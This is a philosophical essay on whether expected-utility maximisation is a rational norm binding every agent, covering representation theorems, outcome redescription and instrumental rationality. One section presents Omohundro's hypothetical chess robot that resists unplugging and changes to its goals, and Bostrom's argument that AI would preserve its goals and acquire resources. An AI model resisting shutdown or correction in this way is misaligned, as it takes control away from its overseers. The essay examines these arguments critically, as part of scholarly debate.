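# Whether expected-utility maximisation is a requirement of rationality binding all agents

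## What expected-utility theory says and what it would mean for it to bind every agent

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Under the theory, an agent (a person, firm, machine or anything else that acts on aims) should weight the value it places on each possible outcome of an option by how likely that outcome is, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, expected-utility theory is now the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the rationality of choosing means to one's ends.

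Economists have often used the theory to predict what people will do, but it does this rather badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many real choices that it gets wrong. The encyclopedia's companion entry on expected utility, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, says at the start that bad predictions do not settle whether people *should* choose as the theory recommends. That is the question in dispute here. Maximising expected utility may be a requirement of rationality for every agent, whatever that agent wants, or only for agents with certain aims, or it may not be one at all.

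For most of the theory's history, whether it binds every agent was a question for philosophers and a few economists. It became more pressing when writers on AI safety began using the theory to reason about machines not yet built. If a norm binds every agent, it binds those machines too, whatever their goals, and one might hope to predict something about their behaviour. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explainer for readers interested in AI, asks, "Why would an Artificial Intelligence care what's academically popular?"

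### Credence, utility and a walk in the rain

Two kinds of number go into the calculation. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, on the probability scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and a utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an option A is the sum, over A's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

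EU(A) = P(o₁ given A) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ given A) × U(o₂) + … and so on for every outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility gives an example that doesn't involve money. Someone going for a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella, and her credence in rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free and least like to get wet. Carrying the umbrella ranks in between, whether or not it rains.

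| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. A second walker has the same credences and ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but assigns utilities of 8 to dry and free, 4 to dry and encumbered, and 2 to wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker should leave it at home.

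The two walkers differ only in how far apart they place the outcomes on a scale from worst to best. Carrying the umbrella is halfway up the scale for the first walker and a third of the way up for the second. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery, which in decision theory means any probability distribution over possible outcomes. This lottery gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst, so its expected utility is four tenths of the way up the scale for both walkers. The first therefore maximises expected utility by carrying the umbrella, and the second by leaving it.

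The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces a standard way of measuring this spacing to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. The walker considers a gamble between her best and worst outcomes and says what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good, to her, as carrying the umbrella for certain. If she says one half, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

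Utility differs from money even when the outcomes are sums of money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper could not. The ticket's average payout is 10,000 ducats for both, but each further ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. Utility also need not measure pleasure or self-interest. The theory also applies to the preferences of a parent who would rather die than let their child die.

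### Means and ends

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. For the two walkers, staying comfortable is a final goal, or nearly one, and taking the umbrella is at most an instrumental one. Expected-utility theory takes an agent's final goals as given and ranks the means of achieving them.

Expected-utility theory puts very few limits on an agent's ends. A third walker might love a drenching, with a utility of 10 for getting wet, 3 for staying dry with free hands and 0 for carrying an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, taking it has 0, and nothing in the theory makes this preference irrational. Decision theory in this form is a deliberately minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick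 Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates decimal places of pi forever. Either AI could have a well-formed utility function. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

### Two kinds of "should"

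Whether the theory binds every agent depends on the conditions under which its "should" applies. Philosophers still use Immanuel Kant's distinction here between hypothetical norms, which apply to an agent only because of something that agent wants, and categorical norms, which apply whatever the agent wants.

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, the philosopher Philippa Foot gives everyday examples of a hypothetical "should" and a non-hypothetical one. We tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home, and we take the advice back if he turns out to be going somewhere else. Etiquette provides the non-hypothetical example, that one should answer a third-person invitation ("Mr and Mrs Smith request the pleasure...") in the third person. We don't withdraw this "should" on learning that a guest finds the rule silly or has never cared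 about manners.

"Wants" here has to cover long-term aims as well as what someone feels like doing at the moment. Foot's would-be respectable philosopher should get up and do some work even on a morning when he doesn't feel like it, because he still has the long-term aim. Kant required more than wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* reads Kant as holding that a hypothetical imperative applies to someone who has *willed* an end, meaning actively committed to it, and that it is not irrational to fail to will the means to something one merely desires.

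It is not obvious whether expected-utility maximisation is a categorical or a hypothetical norm. The particular advice it gives depends on the agent's preferences, and in that respect "take the umbrella" is like "take the train". But the general instruction, to choose whatever has the highest expected utility given one's own beliefs and preferences, was the same for all three walkers even though the advice differed. If that instruction applies to any agent with preferences, whatever else the agent wants, then the norm is categorical, even though its advice varies with those preferences. If it applies only to agents who also want, say, to avoid certain losses, then it is hypothetical and does not bind an agent who lacks that want. One can therefore ask whether the norm binds everyone without supposing that everyone has the same goals.

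### Three claims behind one slogan

"Rational agents maximise expected utility" is the usual slogan. People use it to make at least three different claims:

- (a) One can describe an agent's behaviour as maximising expected utility.
- (b) An agent that has preferences is irrational if those preferences break the theory's axioms, four conditions known as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
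- (c) Every agent has reason to maximise expected utility, whatever it wants.

Claim (a) is descriptive. An agent that fits it is an as-if maximiser, meaning that it may contain no utilities or credences and may never multiply them. Decision theorists disagree about what a utility function is. Some think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat it only as a convenient summary of preferences. On the second view, finding a utility function that fits an agent doesn't reveal a hidden quantity.

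The descriptive claim can also have almost no content. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if one applies it to whole histories of action. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of actions the first walker took last year, including the days she dithered and went back for the umbrella, and 0 to every other sequence. She then counts as having maximised expected utility, and the same method works for anyone, whatever they did. For (a) to have content, we must first restrict what counts as an outcome.

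Claim (b), by contrast, sets a standard that an agent can fail. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea violates transitivity, and according to (b) something is wrong with those preferences, whatever the merits of the drinks. Philosophers call this kind of fault structural irrationality, a failure of one's attitudes to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example from outside decision theory: a person intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it. We can see that something is wrong without knowing whether medicine would suit her.

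Claim (c) is about reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of doing something. Inferring (c) from (b) assumes that one has reason not to be irrational, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall showed in 1983 why this inference needs an argument. In a version of his example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational because these attitudes clash, but it would be odd to conclude that Jo has a reason to pick up the cleaver. Darwall treated the principles of decision theory in the same way. An agent who fails to maximise expected utility, given its own credences and preferences, may be incoherent without ignoring any reason it has.

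Foot's etiquette case shows a similar gap. The rule about invitations applies even to a guest who is indifferent to it, but he can still ask why anyone should follow it, and he might be right to say that it gives him no reason to act. Foot thought the same of morality, which is far more contested. A norm can therefore apply to every agent and still leave open whether every agent has reason to comply. "Binding" can mean that the norm applies to an agent or that the agent has reason to comply with it, and only the second meaning is strong enough for (c).

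### From the norm to AI

In its simplest form, the argument that takes expected utility from the philosophy of choice to predictions about AI has four steps:

1. Rationality requires every agent to maximise expected utility.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will be rational, and so will maximise expected utility.
3. For almost any final goal, maximising expected utility favours acquiring resources and protecting that goal from change.
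4. Therefore, capable AI systems will seek resources and protect their goals from change.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case for the middle of this argument. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) held that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) explains this by arguing that any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for that system to improve itself, so systems able to redesign themselves will become more and more rational.

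Omohundro then imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot maximising expected utility would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. If someone tried to rewrite its utility function so that it also played checkers, the robot would resist, since it would then play less chess. Survival and wealth are purely instrumental goals for the robot, not final goals that anyone gave it.

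Bostrom generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones. He argued that an agent has reason to preserve its final goals because it is more likely to promote them in the future if it still has them then. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, follows this reasoning in presenting self-protection and resource acquisition as by-products of rational decision-making.

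Each step can fail separately. If step 1 is false, capable AI systems might still maximise expected utility, for instance because engineers find that maximisers perform well and build them. If step 1 is true, step 2 might still be false, because agents can fail to meet a requirement. People would be under the same requirement, and they often depart from the theory. Step 2 also depends on what "rational" means. Bostrom's argument is about intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he leaves open whether an agent with that skill would be rational in any fuller sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) divides the question differently, into whether rationality requires coherence, whether a system with limited computing power could achieve it, and whether knowing that a system is coherent would reveal much about what it will do.

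Step 3 could fail even for a flawless maximiser, if its utility function gave enough weight to something that gathering resources would damage. The move to step 4 also needs care, because "favours" is ambiguous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help an agent to realise its goals from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A further claim is that AI systems would pursue power to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that many existing arguments from "this would help" to "the agent will pursue it" assume that AI systems have goals and optimise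 them in something like the expected-utility sense.

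## What the representation theorem proves

That argument about AI starts from the claim that rationality requires every agent to maximise expected utility. The claim usually rests on a theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. The theorem is appealing because its axioms look much weaker than its conclusion. They concern only which of two options an agent prefers, and they don't mention utilities or sums.

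### The four axioms

The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries. In what follows, A, B and C stand for any lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that the agent either prefers A or finds the two equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. For examples, take a traveller from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the axioms in this form:

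- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to judge them equally good. Someone who can't rank a career in dance against one in rural medicine, and doesn't find them equally good either, violates it.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Since the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
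- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A high enough chance of the best makes it worth risking the worst, and a low enough chance does not. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10 still cross the road to pick up a $10 note.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options doesn't change which is better. The traveller must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

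The theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. This excludes anyone who prefers the first kind because they enjoy the suspense of a second draw.

### From preferences to numbers

When the number of outcomes is finite, the proof builds a utility function out of the agent's preferences:

1. Completeness and transitivity let us line up the outcomes from worst to best. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For the traveller, Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1.
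2. For each outcome in between, use Ramsey's method and find the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good. Continuity ensures that there is one. Independence ensures that there is only one, because it makes a higher chance of the best outcome always preferable to a lower one. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the utility of the outcome in between. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.
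3. Now take any lottery at all, and replace each of its prizes with the matching gamble from step 2. Given the other axioms, independence implies that swapping a prize for something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good.
4. The only final prizes left are the best and worst outcomes. The overall chance of the best is the sum, over the original prizes, of each prize's probability times its utility. That sum is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

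Suppose the traveller must choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 0.6 chance of Bangkok, a 0.1 chance of Cardiff and a 0.3 chance of Amsterdam. The second gives an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Replacing Bangkok in the first lottery with its equivalent gamble adds 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to the chance of Cardiff, raising it to 0.55. The first lottery is therefore as good to her as a 0.55 chance of Cardiff, while the second gives a 0.5 chance, so she must prefer the first. Calculating the first lottery's expected utility directly involves the same sum: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

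Once she has ranked the three cities and answered one question about Bangkok, the axioms determine her preferences over every lottery among them, including these two.

Conversely, any agent who ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function satisfies all four axioms. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to have preferences that no utility function fits must reject at least one axiom, and most serious disputes about expected utility are over which one.

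As in Ramsey's method, only the scale and zero point are arbitrary. If u fits an agent's preferences, so does any function au + b with a greater than 0, and no other function does. For instance, we could give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have to be 4, still three quarters of the way up. So we can't use the numbers to compare utilities between people. Two travellers could have identical preferences over all lotteries even if the cities range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

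In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in a raffle. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to rely on her own credences about the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases like hers. Savage's agents rank acts, and each act yields some outcome in every possible state of the world. Suppose an agent would rather stake a prize on a coin landing heads than on its landing tails. Savage took this to show that she thinks heads more likely. One of his axioms ensures that the size of the prize makes no difference to such choices. Another ensures, in effect, that one can divide events into pieces as improbable as one likes, for example by adding more coin tosses. Together with the remaining axioms, these ensure that exactly one probability function fits the agent's comparisons, and Savage interpreted that function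 as her credences. He then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive her utilities.

Savage's result relies on the strong assumption that agents have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. If "drinking lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that produces it when the weather is cold.

### Why being describable as a maximiser is not enough

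The theorem concerns agents who satisfy all four axioms. The person who can't rank dance against rural medicine violates completeness, so the theorem gives no reason to think that she has made a mistake. Any criticism of her needs a separate argument for completeness. The other axioms need arguments too, and the best known of these are money pumps. Many people violate one axiom or another. For example, experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s suggest that people habitually violate transitivity.

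Even for an agent who satisfies the axioms, a utility function of this kind summarises preferences without explaining or justifying them. Bangkok got its utility of 0.75 from the traveller's own preferences, so the first lottery's higher expected utility (0.55 against 0.5) can't be her reason for preferring it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity for which taking expectations is legitimate. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* makes the same point about the standard approach, on which an agent does not prefer an act *because* its expected utility is higher. The post contrasts this with the philosopher Martin Peterson's alternative, in which the agent starts by assigning probabilities.

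In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that the theorem doesn't establish that we ought to maximise expected utility. On their reconstruction, the usual argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that if they do, the theorem guarantees that we can be represented as maximising expected utility, so we ought to maximise it. These premises support only the weaker claim that we ought to be *representable* as maximisers. Someone can be representable as a maximiser without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller.

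Their character Jones shows that the weaker claim doesn't require an agent's preferences to fit his own beliefs and desires. Given what Jones believes and desires, drinking his glass of single malt has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. He still satisfies every axiom as long as his preferences as a whole match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps one who disapproves of alcohol. Yet he is plainly failing to take the means to what he wants, which expected-utility theory is supposed to count as irrational.

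If a blow to the head gave Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but left his own preferences unchanged, he would want Irene Adler to be in danger and know how to put her there, but still prefer to keep her safe. The theorem would assign him the same credences and utilities as before the blow, and these would no longer describe his mind. Meacham and Weisberg allow that such a mind may be impossible, because wanting something may partly consist in being disposed to pursue it, but they reply that this is a further assumption about psychology that the theorem doesn't supply.

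The argument therefore needs an extra premise, which they call Representation Accuracy: if the theorem yields credences and utilities for an agent, those are the agent's real ones. They think the premise fails on every reading. No evidence supports it as a claim about psychology, because nobody has studied people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. Such people might combine their beliefs and desires by a quite different rule, or have no numerical credences at all.

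The other reading makes the premise true by definition, because "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. But then every agent with utilities maximises expected utility automatically, and an agent without them has nothing to maximise, so nobody could break the norm. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. We could always say that they get special satisfaction from cheap groceries. If we add every such impulse to the utility function, though, utility is only what remains of preference after we take out belief, and telling people to maximise it gives them no guidance.

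Defenders of the argument have tried to do without Representation Accuracy, most simply by concluding only that we ought to act *as if* we were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say that this abandons the argument, since it only restates the premise that our preferences should satisfy the axioms. That seems slightly harsh, because it isn't obvious from the axioms that they commit us to ranking every lottery by a weighted sum, and a proof that they do is worth having. But the theorem gives the as-if conclusion no more authority than the axioms already had. Jones also satisfies that conclusion, since he acts as if he were maximising a utility function that isn't his.

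Two other defences concern credences, and would at best support the part of the theory that requires credences to obey the laws of probability. The philosopher David Christensen replaces Representation Accuracy with a norm that if you are more confident of one event than another, you ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. He argues that, for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, only probabilities can meet this norm. Meacham and Weisberg answer that any set of numbers with the same ordering would also meet it. Suppose we replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. An impossible event gets −1, a fair coin landing heads gets 0, and an event with a probability of 3/4 gets 2. The order is unchanged, so the same preferences still meet the norm, but these numbers are not probabilities.

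Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the ordering is real. On this view, the two sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. But then we can no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg point out that it takes no thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but a little thought to decide between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. Part of the reason seems to be the size of the gap in confidence, which an ordering doesn't record.

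Expected-utility maximisation may still be a requirement of rationality. Meacham and Weisberg suggest defending it as philosophers defend ethical claims, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and checking it against considered judgements about cases. But such a defence is open to dispute in a way that a theorem isn't.

### Apples, bananas and carrots

If we ask only that an agent's choices fit the axioms, we can make any choices fit by describing the outcomes as we like. In an example from Bales, an agent starts with an apple, swaps it for a banana, swaps the banana for a carrot, and swaps the carrot for the original apple, paying a penny each time. She ends up with what she started with, minus three pence. She seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, which would violate transitivity.

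Once the outcomes are dated, she prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences involve six different outcomes and contain no cycle. One utility function that fits them assigns 1 to a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, assigns 0 to any other fruit or vegetable at those times, and subtracts 0.01 for each penny spent. Her three trades score 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout scores 1. She is therefore maximising perfectly, and Bales concludes that we can learn nothing about how an agent will behave from knowing only that it acts as if maximising expected utility. Apart from its implications for predicting AI, this is a problem for the norm, because if no conduct could violate it, it doesn't require anything of agents.

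Banning such redescriptions altogether would be too strict. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one to be polite. These choices form a cycle, but they don't seem irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

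The philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Once we distinguish staying at home as a coward from simply staying at home, his preferences are transitive. But the same method also works for much less sensible preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) introduces Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about which companies he sees together. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences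 are transitive too.

Broome proposes limiting these distinctions. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that don't differ in such a way. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may keep his distinction. If the date gives the fruit trader no reason to prefer an apple at one time to an apple at another, then the two count as the same outcome and her preferences are intransitive after all.

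The philosopher Philip Pettit reached a related conclusion by a different route. According to Mamou (2020), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Pettit holds that people are moved by the properties of their options. Going to the cinema might be attractive because one wants to see the film and unattractive because it would disappoint one's mother. We should therefore tell outcomes apart by their properties, and we need everyday psychology to guide us. Decision theory can't do this by itself because it starts from a list of outcomes.

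Broome's limit makes transitivity a real constraint again, but only by adding a norm about what one may prefer. The fruit trader might insist that she does care about the dates. Her dated preferences are consistent, so the axioms give us no grounds for overruling her. To do that, we have to say that a date is not the kind of thing that justifies a preference, even if she cares about it. The theory placed no restriction on the third walker's love of a drenching, but with this limit it does restrict preferences about the minute at which someone holds an apple.

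Broome used this result against followers of David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (first published in 1993) defines a Humean as someone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself. A moderate Humean adds that some *patterns* of preference are irrational, which is how most people understand expected-utility theory. Broome argued that this moderate position is unstable, because no pattern of practical preferences is irrational unless we limit how outcomes can be described, and those limits make some individual preferences irrational.

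Some have tried to keep the axioms' force without such a norm. James Dreier, a philosopher sympathetic to the moderate Humean, points out that redescribing the outcomes creates new obligations. If Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, since refusing the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still choose the mountains, his preferences really are intransitive. Transitivity therefore places some constraint on attitudes. But Filipović observes that Herb could easily have the imaginary preferences Dreier asks for, and he would look no more sensible for having them.

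Mamou thinks Broome has looked for the fault in the wrong place. He argues that decision theory always assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both the coarse description and the fine one do this, and once we know which is right, his preferences are either transitive or not. Choosing the description requires a separate theory, which Mamou calls a theory of representation. In principle, this protects decision theory from the charge of emptiness, but someone still has to choose the description. Herb cares which shares he sees side by side, so his preferences will be rational again under a description that includes everything he cares about.

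Filipović argues that every solution faces one of two difficulties. If the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, almost any preferences will pass as rational. Otherwise, we need a further theory of which concerns count, and it is hard to see where to draw the line. Suppose cowardice is not why Maurice refuses to go to the mountains, but he knows he would feel silly spending the day at home watching a documentary about them. To decide whether feeling silly is enough to make staying at home a different outcome, we must already have a view on whether his preference is reasonable.

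The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more relaxed response, accepting that the theory permits everything and using it to organise and measure an agent's beliefs and desires. The theory may be useful for that, but used this way it doesn't set a standard that an agent can fail to meet. Filipović prefers to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains and not in others. On that view Herb is irrational and Maurice is not, but transitivity is no longer a norm for every agent in every choice.

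## Whether the norm's authority comes from an agent's desires

The theorem gives expected-utility maximisation no more authority than its axioms have, so the axioms must get their authority from somewhere else. Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through a simpler and much older rule, that one should take the means to one's ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that nearly everyone who accepts any requirements of coherence includes this one. If this rule holds only for agents with a certain desire, it would be surprising for the far more demanding norm of maximising expected utility to hold for everyone. If it holds for every agent, there is at least one categorical norm of practical reason, and the axioms might be others.

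### Reasons that come from desires

According to the Humean view, what an agent has reason to do depends on what it wants. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on practical reason, point out that the agent's reasons need not mention its desires. When a passer-by helps a stranger with a heavy suitcase, her reason can be that the stranger needs help. But on the Humean view, this need is a reason for her only because she has a suitable desire, such as wanting to help people in difficulty, so someone without such a desire would not have that reason.

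Humeans can disagree about whether an agent's reasons depend on what would in fact satisfy her desires or on what she believes would satisfy them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, a woman who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. She has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic only on the second view. Expected-utility theory follows the second view, because it starts from the agent's credences.

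Hume himself seems to have gone further. He held that reason's role is to discover what is true or false. Desires and actions are neither, so they can't conflict with reason, except in the loose sense that they may come from an irrational belief. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. By the same argument, someone who wants an end, knows how to achieve it and doesn't try isn't irrational either. Most modern Humeans find this conclusion too extreme, so they keep the rule about means and ends and drop Hume's scepticism. Donald Hubin (2001) defends the modern view in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* and remarks that Hume seems not to have been a Humean in the usual sense.

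In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, Max Albert treats decision theory as a hypothetical imperative, which people should follow because doing so is in their interest. That claim has to be checked for each version of the theory, and Albert thinks it is false of the version that uses an agent's own credences, often called Bayesianism. But he links von Neumann and Morgenstern's version to the propensity interpretation of probability, on which a probability is a physical tendency, such as a die's tendency to land on six. Someone who accepts that interpretation would agree, at least in simple problems, that it is in her interest to choose as the theory recommends. The norm might then apply to someone buying a raffle ticket, but not to a mountaineer who has only her own estimate of the weather. It would not bind anyone whose interests it didn't serve.

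Even when following expected-utility theory is a means to a person's ends, the question remains why she should take the means to her ends.

### Korsgaard's challenge

Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, complains that most philosophers accept the means-end rule without explaining why it has any force. She argues that the explanation can't be a further end. If the rule applied to people only because they wanted to be effective, someone who had other ends but didn't care about being effective could neglect the means to all of them without making any mistake. Yet she is exactly the sort of person we would want to call irrational. Even if evolution has given everybody the desire to be effective, that desire is contingent, as Stephen Finlay (2009) notes in *Against All Reason?*, and the requirement doesn't seem to lapse for a person who lacks it.

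Cullity and Gaut conclude that the rule is categorical, although the advice we get from it depends on our ends. They compare it to a rule of logic. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, should either conclude that the match is off or give up one of those beliefs, whatever she is inclined to think about the match. Similarly, someone with an end should either pursue what she reasonably believes is an acceptable means to it or give up the end, whatever she feels about the rule.

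Korsgaard also argues against Hume, and Hubin sets out her argument as one dilemma inside another. On her reading, Hume thinks that people's ends are whatever they want most, and that what they do shows what they want most. Nobody can then fail to pursue their ends, and a rule that nobody can break can't guide anyone. To avoid this, Humeans must separate people's ends from what they do. They could count only the ends that people have reason to want, but that means assessing ends as well as means, which Humeans think reason can't do. Or they could count what people *really* want, as opposed to whatever tempts them at the moment, but then they need a norm that people ought to pursue what they really want, and that norm isn't about means.

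Korsgaard argues that the means-end rule gets its authority from autonomy, the capacity to give laws to oneself. A person makes an end binding on herself by willing it, not merely wanting it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she adds that unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any.

That addition is harder to accept. Jo's attitudes about killing Jay clashed, and we could see that without supposing anyone ought to want Jay dead. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, likewise argues that norms about means could exist without any moral norms. But even if Korsgaard is wrong about required ends, she may be right that the means-end rule doesn't depend on a desire.

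### Why another desire would not help

James Dreier, who is broadly Humean, reaches the same conclusion by adapting Lewis Carroll's 1895 story in which Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a simple proof. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that if what the Tortoise has granted is true, the two sides must be equal. The Tortoise grants that too, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises of this kind for ever, because however many the Tortoise accepts, it still has to infer the conclusion from them.

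Dreier's version concerns the rule that if you desire something and believe that an action will get it for you, you ought to do that action. Suppose Ann wants to get warm and believes that lighting the stove would warm her, but she doesn't apply the rule.

1. Her desire and her belief do not move her to light the stove.
2. We suggest that what she lacks is a desire to do as the rule requires, and we give her one.
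3. She now has a new end, complying with the rule, and believes that lighting the stove is a means to it. To get from there to the stove, she has to apply the rule to her new end. She doesn't apply the rule.
4. We give her another desire, to comply with the rule in the case of her desire to comply with the rule. She now has one more end and still takes no means to it.

If Ann doesn't apply the rule, giving her more desires won't get her to the stove. If she did apply it, wanting to be warm would be enough. Troy Jollimore (2005) discusses an argument of this kind in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* and adds that Ann needn't consciously accept the rule, but only be motivated in the way it requires.

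According to Cullity and Gaut's summary, Dreier infers that an agent must follow the rule to have any practical reasons. He thinks no other proposed norm has this status, including moral norms. Humeans would then have to accept one norm that doesn't depend on desire, but they were already relying on it.

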